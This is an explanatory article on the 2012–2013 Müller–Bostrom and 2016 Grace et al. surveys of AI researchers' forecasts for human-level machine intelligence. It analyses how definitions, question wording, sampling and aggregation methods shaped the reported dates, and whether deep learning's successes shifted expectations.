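# What AI researchers surveyed between 2012 and 2016 expected about human-level AI

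## Who was surveyed, and what did "human-level AI" mean?

Between 2012 and 2016, two teams asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do the work people do. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers then at the University of Oxford, ran a survey from November 2012 to about May 2013. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and four colleagues ran another in May and June 2016. The two surveys are the main record of what researchers expected while deep learning was becoming the leading method in AI.

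Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. A neural network is a program in which simple units pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. The backpropagation algorithm compares the network's output with the output its makers want, then adjusts the weights layer by layer, from last to first. Researchers knew in 1986 that this worked, but as Hsu recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025), neural networks could not consistently beat other kinds of machine learning until the web supplied far more data and graphics chips supplied enough computing power. In 2012, AlexNet combined neural networks with both. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, trained it on a computer in a bedroom at his parents' house, working with Ilya Sutskever and their adviser Geoffrey Hinton, and presented it in Florence that October. In that year's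 ImageNet contest, where programs label photographs, a version of AlexNet failed to include the right label among its five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Almost none of the leading papers in computer vision had used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards.

The next two landmarks were in games. In February 2015 the journal *Nature* published a DeepMind network that had learned 49 Atari video games from the pixels and the score alone. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* uses a scale on which random play counts as 0% and a professional games tester as 100%. On that scale, the network played at about the tester's level across the whole set. Then, from 9 to 15 March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records that the program won every game except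 the fourth. AlphaGo combined deep neural networks with search and practice against itself. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), says the win came a decade earlier than many experts had thought possible. The first replies to the 2016 survey arrived seven weeks after the last game.

### The 2012–2013 survey

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups. Each person got an email with a personal link and up to two reminders, except in the Greek association, where the request went to a mailing list.

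| Group | Who belonged to it | When asked | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 43 of 88 | 49% |
| AGI | Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | About ten days after the conferences of December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 26 of 250 | 10% |
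| TOP100 | The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | May 2013 | 29 of 100 | 29% |

The four groups differed widely. Most of the PT-AI participants were theorists who did no technical work, and many distrusted large claims about easy progress. Almost all the AGI participants did technical work, but they were committed to the minority view that AI research should leave narrow engineering problems and return to building general intelligence. The Greek association admits only published AI researchers. The TOP100 authors were senior and mostly technical, and many were American.

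People answered more readily if they knew who was asking. Of the 170 replies, 115 came from people who had attended the PT-AI conference, which Müller had organized, or one of the two Oxford meetings, which Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted. Only 29 came from the most-cited authors, who are probably the people newspaper readers picture when they see the words "AI experts". The number of respondents is probably a little under 170, because Müller and Bostrom sent people who belonged to more than one group a single invitation but counted their reply once for each group.

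Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for their questionnaire because every existing term had drawbacks. "Artificial general intelligence" was closely associated with one of the four groups surveyed, and "singularity" with a particular set of opinions. "Human-level intelligence" is hard to define, and they expected it to put people off. They defined HLMI by what a machine can do, without reference to how it works or whether it thinks. The first question was which lines of research would contribute most to HLMI, partly to get people thinking about what it would involve before they estimated the year it would arrive.

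### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) chose their sample more uniformly, contacting the researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 (21%) replied. Three of the five people behind the survey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Müller and Bostrom had also worked, but researchers didn't have to know the organizers or attend their events to be invited.

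Grace and colleagues left the survey's content and goals out of their invitation email. Müller and Bostrom, by contrast, had told recipients that the answers would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, so every recipient could tell roughly what the survey was for. Grace and colleagues also offered money for completing the survey, promised confidentiality and kept it to about twelve minutes.

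To keep the 2016 survey short, its organizers gave each person a random selection of the questions. Most respondents were asked about HLMI, and a smaller number about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), each researcher also saw four of 32 milestones, which were narrow tasks such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. The forecast for any one milestone therefore rests on only 24 to 52 answers. But because the questions were assigned at random, people who saw different wordings differed only by chance, so a large gap between their answers is very likely an effect of the wording.

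### Two definitions under one name

Both surveys asked about HLMI but defined it differently. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues defined it as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The wording in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* adds instructions to ignore tasks in which being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

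A system that could do three-quarters of all occupations, including bookkeeping, lorry driving, teaching arithmetic and customer service, about as well as the average person in each job would be HLMI by the 2012–2013 definition. It would still qualify if it could not perform surgery or do original mathematics and an hour of its work cost twice an hour of human wages. A system with those limits would fall well short of the 2016 definition because it could not do some tasks, would be no better than people at the others, and would cost too much.

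AI Impacts reports that the 2016 team rewrote the definition partly because they feared that earlier respondents had taken it to mean a fairly low level of performance. Grace and colleagues note that a more demanding definition should produce later dates, other things being equal. The headline years of the two surveys are therefore forecasts of different events.

The older definition may be harder to meet in one respect. Read literally, it requires a single machine that can do most professions, whereas the 2016 definition refers to "machines", so a separate specialized machine for each task would satisfy it. It is unknown whether the 2012–2013 respondents read the older definition literally. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one anonymous respondent asked whether a system built for one profession qualifies. If it does, this person thought, the target might already have been met,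 depending on how finely one divides the professions, since "scientist" could be one profession or several hundred. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer was also unsure what "most human professions" meant. Müller and Bostrom concede that they should perhaps have said whether "most" referred to a list of professions or to the jobs that most working people do. The 2016 definition avoids that ambiguity by requiring "every task".

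### Two ways to ask for a date

A forecast of this kind is a curve showing the probability that the event will have happened by each year. It starts near zero and rises over time. No one can draw the whole curve in a twelve-minute survey, so the organizers ask for a few points on it, either by giving a year and asking for the probability or by giving a probability and asking for the year.

In a fixed-probability question, respondents estimate when HLMI will reach a given probability. One question from 2016 asked, in effect, how many years it would take for there to be a 50% probability that HLMI exists. In a fixed-year question, respondents instead estimate the probability that HLMI will exist by a given time, such as 20 years from now. Someone with a settled view should give consistent forecasts in both formats, so a person who answers "20 years" to the 2016 question should answer "50%"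 when asked about HLMI in 20 years.

To find out when respondents expected HLMI, Müller and Bostrom used only fixed-probability questions, which asked for the years by which its chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never". Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed-probability questions and the other half fixed-year questions. For HLMI, the fixed-year questions asked for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years, where 40 was a typing error for 50. The two halves did not give equivalent answers, and Grace and colleagues averaged them because they knew of no evidence that either type of question produces better forecasts.

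### Who did not answer

In the 2012–2013 survey, 69% of the people invited did not reply, and in the 2016 survey, 79% did not. If their views differ from those of the respondents, the results suffer from non-response bias. For example, people who consider human-level AI a fantasy may not take the time to estimate when it will arrive.

Müller and Bostrom's invitation to the most-cited authors asked people to reply even, or especially, if they thought the survey was misguided. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher whose 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* attacked the field's ambitions, was invited because he had been a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference. He wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," and called the exercise a waste of time.

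Some sceptics took part, and several complained. J. Mark Bishop, in a comment on the PT-AI website, suspected "an over-optimistic bias" unless the sample came from a broad range of engineers and technologists who actually work in AI. Bishop also could answer the question about dates only with "never", which Müller and Bostrom left out of their averages. Tom Ziemke objected that most of the questions made sense only for people who believe HLMI is possible. Bishop had a point about the sample, since the AGI group supplied 42% of the replies and its median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was eight to ten years earlier than that of any other group.

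To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI sooner than their group had. The one from PT-AI gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI that fell between that group's median and mean. Müller and Bostrom say that the sample is too small to judge confidently, but that they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates.

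That is fair, but the check is weak evidence. Twenty-five of the 28 refused a second time, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's opinion would be among them. The three who answered after a personal email had probably just been busy before. The check also left out the Greek association, where nine in ten members had not responded, because Müller and Bostrom had no record of who on its mailing list had answered.

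For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues compared people instead of opinions. They looked up public information on 406 respondents (more than the 352 they report elsewhere, a difference the paper does not explain) and on 399 randomly chosen authors who had not replied. The two sets had studied in much the same parts of the world. In other ways they differed:

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
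| Average citations | 2,740 | 4,528 |
| Average years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% |

Respondents had about 40% fewer citations than non-respondents, which doesn't look small, although Grace and colleagues call these differences small. A few famous researchers can distort an average like this, but the gap is about as wide on a logarithmic scale, which reduces their influence. Newer and less prominent researchers were therefore overrepresented in the 2016 survey. This is less worrying because, among those who answered, neither citations nor seniority predicted when a person expected HLMI. The region where someone had studied predicted it strongly, but the sample was close to balanced by region.

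This kind of comparison cannot detect differences of opinion between people with the same career, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. The vague invitation was better protection, because people could not easily refuse the survey over its subject before they knew what the subject was.

Grace argued this at length in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method that mainly concerns a much larger successor survey from 2023. In that survey, 95% of the people who answered any question finished, so few can have quit on seeing the topic. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. These are good arguments against the charge that worried researchers inflated the risk figures, but they bear less directly on the dates, and they come from people who answered seven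 years after the 2016 survey. Researchers who had studied in Asia replied less often than others in 2023 and expected HLMI sooner, so a perfectly balanced sample would have given a somewhat earlier forecast. Asia was also underrepresented in 2016, with 30.5% of respondents and 34.3% of non-respondents, though a gap of that size could easily be chance.

Selection also happens before anyone sends an invitation. Sam Freed, who answered the 2012–2013 survey, remarked that only strong optimism about the foreseeable future made it worth being in the field of human-like AI at all. People who think a problem is hopeless tend to work on something else, so no list of conference authors will include them. Grace accepts that some bias probably remains from people who are invited but don't respond, and suggests measuring it by paying some of them far more than the $50 offered in 2023 and seeing whether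 their answers differ.

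## When did respondents expect human-level AI?

### The 2012–2013 answers

In the 2012–2013 survey, the median forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI, by the older definition, was 2040. Müller and Bostrom break the answers down by group:

| Group | 10% chance (median) | 50% chance (median) | 90% chance (median) | 50% chance (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
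| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |
| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 |

AI Impacts' summary page *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most-cited authors, but these are the figures for all respondents, probably copied from the wrong row.

The large AGI group strongly influenced the pooled date of 2040. The date of 2050 better reflects what the most prominent researchers thought.

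The pooled mean year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2081, 41 years after the median of 2040. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so an answer could fall at most 28 years before the median but almost 3,000 years after it. With about 163 people naming a year, changing one answer from 2040 to 3000 would have raised the mean by nearly six years and hardly moved the median.

Neither average includes people who ticked "never". Two did so for a 10% chance, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%. Someone who ticked "never" for 90% may still have thought HLMI possible, for example if they expected the odds to level off at 80%. A median can include these answers by ranking them last, but a mean can't include them. Including the seven at 50% would move the median three or four places in a line of 170, so it would probably stay near 2040. Including the 28 at 90% would move the median 14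 places, to the year by which 60% of the named dates fall, so the 90% date for the whole group is probably later than 2075. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports the 2023 successor to the 2016 survey, kept the "never" answers and entered each as 100 million years.

### The 2016 forecast

The aggregate forecast in Grace and colleagues' survey was a 10% chance of HLMI, by the stricter 2016 definition, within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

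The figure of 45 years is not a median of people's answers. According to AI Impacts, the medians on the fixed-probability question were 15 years for a 10% chance, 40 for 50% and 100 for 90%. The 40-year median, which AI Impacts gives as 2057, is the one to compare with the 2012–2013 medians, because it comes from the same kind of question and was summarized in the same way. It is also close to the results of a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asked a broader range of people an almost identical question. Grace and colleagues note that Walsh's medians were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, so surveying only machine learning researchers probably made little difference to the date.

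Half the 2016 sample were asked how likely human-level AI was by fixed years, so they never named a year themselves. To combine the two halves, Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers. Gamma curves start at zero, rise, and level off towards 100%. The shape parameter controls how long the probability stays low before it climbs, and the scale parameter stretches the curve along the time axis. The fitting procedure picks the shape and scale that minimise the sum of squared differences between the probabilities the person gave and the height of the curve at the same times. Grace and colleagues then took the mean of all respondents' probabilities for every future year. The headline date is the year in which that mean reaches 50%.

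Suppose there are two respondents. A gives HLMI a 50% chance of existing within 20 years, B gives it a 50% chance within 100 years, and both forecasts follow gamma curves of shape 2. Each respondent's probability that HLMI exists after *t* years is then 1 − (1 + *t*/θ)e^(−*t*/θ), where the scale θ is about 11.9 years for A and 59.6 for B.

| Years from now | A's probability | B's probability | Average |
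|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 5% | 27% |
| 40 | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| 60 | 96% | 27% | 61% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 50% | 75% |

The average reaches 50% at about 40 years, earlier than the midpoint between 20 and 100, which is 60. A is fairly sure that HLMI will exist by year 40, so a 15% chance from B is enough to bring the average to 50%.

Extreme answers affect an average of probabilities much less than an average of years. If B's date moved from 100 years to 1,000, the mean of the two dates would rise from 60 years to 510, but the averaged curve would still cross 50% at about 81 years. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Adamczewski reports that the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor in the 2023 survey was about 784,000 years because of those 100-million-year entries, while the median was 70 years.

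The drawback is that the averaged curve may not match any respondent's view. In the example, the 50% at 40 years is the average of one person's 85% and another's 15%. Adamczewski found a similar split in the 2023 answers on full automation, where one cluster of respondents was near 0% and another near 100% for both 2080 and 2100.

A gamma curve also usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's answers. One respondent in 2023 gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers reached 99.98% by then. When Adamczewski instead used curves that pass exactly through all three points, the aggregate barely changed.

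A more serious problem is that every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so the method treats someone who doubts that HLMI will ever exist as expecting it late. A former AI Impacts employee makes this point in the blog post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* and warns against trusting the curves far beyond the years in the questions.

### How the wording moved the dates

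AI Impacts gives the 2016 medians for both types of question:

| Event | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (2016 definition) | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10%, 30% (last figure is for 40 years) |
| Full automation of labor | 50, 90, 200 | 0%, 0.01%, 3% |
| Automation of the job of AI researcher | 25, 50, 100 | 0%, 1%, 10% |
| Automation of the job of surgeon | 10, 30, 50 | 5%, 20%, 50% |

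Respondents gave a median answer of 40 years when asked how long it would be until HLMI had a 50% chance, but a median probability of 30% when asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years. The gap was larger for the job of AI researcher, which was given a 50% chance of automation at 50 years when the question asked for a date, but a 10% chance within 50 years when it asked for a probability. Questions that fixed the year and asked for a probability produced later forecasts for most of the jobs and tasks in the survey.

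The effect persisted in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, where the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away with fixed-probability questions and 34 years away with fixed-year questions. One plausible cause is that a fixed-probability question assumes the chance will reach 90% some day. A doubter has to name a year or reject that premise, but can answer 0% to a fixed-year question.

The answers on full automation of labor are harder to explain. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet the aggregate forecast gave full automation a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years, by 2138, which is 77 years later than HLMI. On the fixed-year questions, the median chance within 20 years was a thousand times higher for HLMI than for full automation. Respondents even expected HLMI before the automation of AI researchers'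 jobs, although machines that can do every task could also do those jobs.

The gap exceeded 60 years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys alike, and Grace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they did not know what accounted for it. They and the former employee consider several explanations:

- Only the HLMI questions told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The former employee doubts that most respondents read closely enough for this to matter.
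- Respondents may have thought about when society would actually hand over all jobs to machines, although the instructions told them to consider only what was feasible.
- "Task" may suggest something narrow and well specified, or something mental, while an occupation includes physical work and vague responsibilities. *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* favours an explanation of this kind.
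- The question about full automation came after questions about particular jobs, which may have made people think harder about the obstacles.

The 2016 results give some support to the last explanation. Before estimating when all labor would be automated, respondents had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen. Their median estimates for that occupation were 50, 100 and 200 years, almost the same as the 50, 90 and 200 they then gave for all labor. They seem to have carried their answer over from one question to the next. If so, the later dates for full automation reflect more thought about hard cases than the HLMI dates do. That is a reason not to dismiss them, although a single vivid example can also mislead people.

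The same sample of researchers, over the same eight weeks, put something like human-level AI 40, 45, 90 or 122 years away, depending on the question and the arithmetic. No single figure is the date researchers expected, so readers need to know which question each one answers. The 122-year figure is especially fragile. The fixed-year questions stopped at 50 years, when the median chance of full automation was still only 3%, so for half the sample any later estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curves. "Not for a very long time, and perhaps never" is a fairer summary of those answers than 2138.

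Writers who cite these surveys usually pick the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 works citing the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

Adamczewski proposes treating the questions about HLMI and full automation as two wordings of one question and combining them with equal weight, using the median probability for each year instead of the mean. With the 2023 data, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The original method gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Adamczewski advises against quoting the 50% date alone, and would also show how much respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities between 1% and 60%.

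It's not obvious that the two questions should be combined. If people misunderstood one of them, the combined estimate still includes half of that error, and its 50% date of 2073 is not close to the date from either question. Adamczewski replies that earlier analyses had already merged the fixed-probability and fixed-year answers, so anyone who objects to merging should separate those too. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it supports publishing four separate curves just as well. The advice to quote a range is sound either way.

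### Where respondents had studied

According to AI Impacts, more than half of those asked in 2016 thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, but they overestimated how much researchers agreed. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years for respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia, and within 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. For the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Many of the people educated in Asia had since moved elsewhere, so some respondents on opposite sides of this gap may have worked in the same laboratory.

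Grace and colleagues also ran a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic matters when the others stay the same. Its coefficients imply that North American respondents expected the wait for human-level AI to be nearly three times as long as Asian respondents did, and that European respondents expected it to be about 1.7 times as long as Asian respondents did. The effects of gender, citations and seniority could not be distinguished from chance.

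The gap between Asian and North American respondents varied by question. Both groups expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job in a little over 10 years. The 50% date for surgeons was 31 years away among Asian respondents and 41 among North Americans, and the date for full automation of labor was 104 years away among Asian respondents and 169 among North Americans. Europeans gave the earliest date for automating AI researchers' work, at 80 years, compared with 109 for Asian respondents and 124 for North Americans. The Asian figures are also inconsistent, because the date for automating AI research is five years later than the date for automating all occupations. Only 97 people were asked about full automation, so the regional figures for it are rough.

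Grace and colleagues found a regional gap again in 2022 and 2023, though in 2023 respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI only 11 years sooner than everyone else combined. The 2016 respondents had published at the same two conferences and knew the same research, yet their forecasts differed by 44 years depending on where they had gone to university. Something besides the technical evidence probably shaped their answers, which is a reason for caution about treating the dates as expert knowledge.

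### After HLMI

In both surveys, the median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines would far surpass humans within two years of HLMI. The median chance of this happening within 30 years of HLMI was 75% in 2012–2013 (50% among the most-cited authors) and 50% in 2016. Müller and Bostrom found a mean probability of 13% that the long-run effect on humanity would be bad and 18% that it would be extremely bad, meaning an existential catastrophe. Among the most-cited authors, the means were 13% and 8%. The 2016 medians were 10% for a bad outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. A few very worried respondents can raise a mean a lot without changing the median, so the difference between 18% and 5% is not evidence that researchers had become less worried.

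## Did deep learning change what researchers expected?

### Which approaches looked promising in 2012–2013

Nobody asked the respondents in either survey whether deep learning would lead to human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom came nearest. Their first question offered 17 options and asked which "might contribute the most" to HLMI, by the older definition. These are the most popular options and a few others:

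| Option | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that join memory, perception and reasoning in one system) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms found by modelling the brain (computational neuroscience) | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems (machines that learn by acting through a body) | 34.9% |
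| Methods currently completely unknown | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

Neural networks came fourth of the 17 options, about four people behind the two that tied for second. Fast hardware and large datasets, the other two ingredients of AlexNet, came just below. But the shares add up to more than 470%, so the average respondent chose nearly five options, and choosing one didn't imply much commitment to it. Almost a third of respondents thought that something nobody had yet invented would matter.

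The PT-AI group received the question about a month after Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence, and the most-cited authors received it seven months after the presentation. Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups, except that 46% of the AGI group ticked whole brain emulation and none of the most-cited authors did. With groups as small as 26 people, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

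The list included neither "deep learning" nor "machine learning", so someone who expected a lot from machine learning but had no particular faith in neural networks had no obvious box to tick. One anonymous respondent objected, in the comments PT-AI published, that there should have been a box for machine learning in general instead of one for neural networks. Müller and Bostrom call the options an eclectic mix and say the particular choices are "not of much significance".

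Some respondents also seem to have answered carelessly. About 30 ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only seven ticked "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. Most of the 30 must either have skipped the second question or named a year despite saying that no method would contribute to HLMI. Perhaps they took the option to mean that no *single* method would be enough.

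Müller and Bostrom also asked the question to find out whether people who favoured a particular approach expected a longer or shorter wait. They found no relevant correlation. Respondents who favoured neural networks in 2012–2013 did not expect human-level AI noticeably sooner than those who didn't.

Some respondents thought the field was moving fast. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, mentioned self-driving cars, progress in machine learning and IBM's Watson, which had beaten the champion Ken Jennings at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Selman thought big data, more processing power, better sensors and AI techniques were together speeding up the field. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote that "current progress is rapid." None of the comments on the PT-AI page mentions deep learning by name.

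Other respondents disagreed. Robert Wenzel, who had been going to AI conferences since the 1990s, saw no significant progress in that time. Fabio Bonsignorio thought current approaches had hit critical bottlenecks, because harder tasks required exponentially more complex systems. An anonymous respondent thought only "automatic learning" was promising, but that it would need many decades and methods not yet known. The most specific forecast came from Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu Laboratories, who in 2013 expected HLMI between 2017 and 2025. Yamakawa based this on neuroscience rather than deep learning, expecting researchers to learn how the neocortex and hippocampus work by about 2019.

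### How fast progress seemed in 2016

Grace and colleagues report that 67% of respondents to their 2016 survey thought progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and 10% thought it had been faster in the first half. A table in the same paper gives 65% and 11%, with 24% answering "about equal". The median career was six years, so a typical respondent was comparing about 2010 to 2013 with 2013 to 2016, which is almost a comparison of the years before and after AlexNet.

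The question didn't mention deep learning, though that is the obvious explanation for the reported acceleration. Grace and colleagues say the question was about machine learning, but the wording in AI Impacts' printout is "your area", meaning the area the person had worked in longest. Researchers tend to move into areas that are doing well, and those areas produce more conference papers, so a sample of conference authors would probably report some acceleration in any year. No one asked researchers the same question in 2006, so there is nothing to compare the 67% with.

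The same block of questions provided a third way to forecast human-level AI. Each person estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it. If an area had come 30% of the way in six years, it would need another 14 years at the same pace. The economist Robin Hanson devised this method and, according to AI Impacts, found that it implied much longer waits than direct questions did. The method assumes a steady pace, so its dates are too late if progress is accelerating, as most respondents believed.

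The organizers also asked what had been driving progress. Each person who got these questions saw three of five imaginary versions of the previous decade and estimated how much less progress there would have been. AI Impacts gives the medians:

| Imagined change | Progress lost (median) | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 |
| Computing costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 50% | 64 |
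| Half the effort on training datasets | 40% | 71 |
| Half the funding | 40% | 68 |
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 71 |

On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold fall in cost is slightly more than half of a twentyfold fall. The median respondent therefore thought that halving the improvement in hardware would have reduced progress about as much as halving the flow of new ideas. That fits the history of deep learning, in which an algorithm from the 1980s worked well only once better chips and more data were available.

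The table isn't a ranking of the inputs, because the five cuts differ in size and the inputs overlap. Funding, for example, pays for both researchers and computers. People also answer "50" when they don't have a better estimate.

AI Impacts' printout of the full questionnaire contains no question about whether deep learning, or any other approach, would lead to HLMI. Deep networks appear only in the background notes to a few milestones, mostly as examples of inefficient learning. According to the notes, deep networks often needed hundreds of images to learn a category, and the Atari program had needed hundreds of hours of play. For a milestone about Go, the organizers pointed out that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his lifetime.

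Another set of answers suggests that respondents were wary of the excitement. AI Impacts reports that 74 people described the misunderstandings they saw behind public concern about AI risk. Thirteen said that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate, and two said that people overestimate it. A question about misguided fears is more likely to draw the first answer than the second, but these people answered only weeks after AlphaGo's victory.

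### Did the dates move?

Researchers surveyed in January and February 2017 gave later dates for human-level AI than Müller and Bostrom's respondents had, despite recent advances in deep learning. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, reasoned that these advances might have made human-level AI seem closer, and tested this by surveying 200 authors from two general AI conferences and 101 roboticists, using Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI.

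| Poll | Respondents | Event | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence | Passing a Turing test (being mistaken for a human in conversation) | 2040 |
| 2011 | 35 people at the Winter Intelligence Conference | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| 2012–2013 | All 170 respondents | HLMI, older definition | 2040 |
| 2013 | The 29 most-cited authors among them | HLMI, older definition | 2050 |
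| 2016 | NIPS and ICML authors, fixed-probability question | HLMI, stricter definition | 2057 |
| 2017 | 200 AI researchers | HLMI, older definition | 2061 |
| 2017 | 101 roboticists | HLMI, older definition | 2065 |

Müller and Bostrom warn that predictions about AI tend to be for about 25 years in the future, no matter when they are made. The medians in these polls are 27 to 48 years ahead, and the most recent polls have the longest.

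AI Impacts calls the date of 2057 surprising after so much progress in machine learning, but less so because the definition had changed. The 2017 poll weakens that explanation because it used the older, looser definition and still produced slightly later dates. Either the definition made little difference or something else offset its effect.

The mix of respondents explains more. Walsh suspected that people who work on artificial general intelligence would expect it early, and the large AGI group did make the 2012–2013 date earlier. Replacing the pooled date of 2040 with the most-cited authors' date of 2050 removes about half of the 21-year gap between Müller and Bostrom's respondents and the AI researchers of 2017. The 2050 date comes from only 29 people, so chance could account for a good part of the rest.

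Walsh also gave people fixed options (2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never") instead of letting them pick any year, and estimated the median by interpolating between the two nearest dates. A median of 2061 therefore means that fewer than half of the AI researchers chose a date up to 2050 and more than half chose a date up to 2075. Because the exact year comes from the interpolation, the four-year difference between the medians for AI researchers and roboticists means very little.

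Another difference is that the 2017 respondents had just judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation. This may have led them to give later dates, as the 2016 respondents who had to think about particular jobs first gave much later dates for full automation than others gave for HLMI. But the questionnaire alone doesn't push everyone towards late dates, since Walsh put the same questions to non-experts reading an article on the news site The Conversation, and they gave a median of 2039.

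The simplest reading is that researchers' views hardly changed, and that the polls differ mainly because they sampled different people. The best test would be to ask the same people twice. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that some of the 2016 respondents were surveyed again in late 2019. Their aggregate forecast for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, a difference that could be due to chance.

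Mainstream researchers may, however, have become less sceptical about human-level AI between 2006 and 2013. In 2006, at a Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years of AI research, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom, who obtained the unpublished results, report that 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% "never". In their own survey, only 4% ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI. The comparison is uncertain, because simulating every aspect of human intelligence is much harder than doing most jobs, and some of those who voted "never" may have been thinking of emotion or consciousness. Even if the shift was real, much of it probably came before deep learning had any famous successes.

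Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, ran a poll in March 2016 that people often contrast with Müller and Bostrom's. According to Walsh, Etzioni asked 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when "we will achieve Superintelligence", and 80 replied, including Geoffrey Hinton and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. None of them chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never".

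Those answers are compatible with quite early dates for HLMI, although they look sceptical. Etzioni defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, far beyond a machine that can do most jobs. The most-cited authors in 2013 gave a median date of 2050 for HLMI and thought superintelligence had an even chance of following within 30 years. Someone with those views would have ticked "more than 25 years", and so would someone who expected superintelligence in the year 3000. Etzioni also didn't say how probable superintelligence had to be by the chosen date. Walsh notes that if the question meant a 90% chance, the answers resemble those of 2012–2013.

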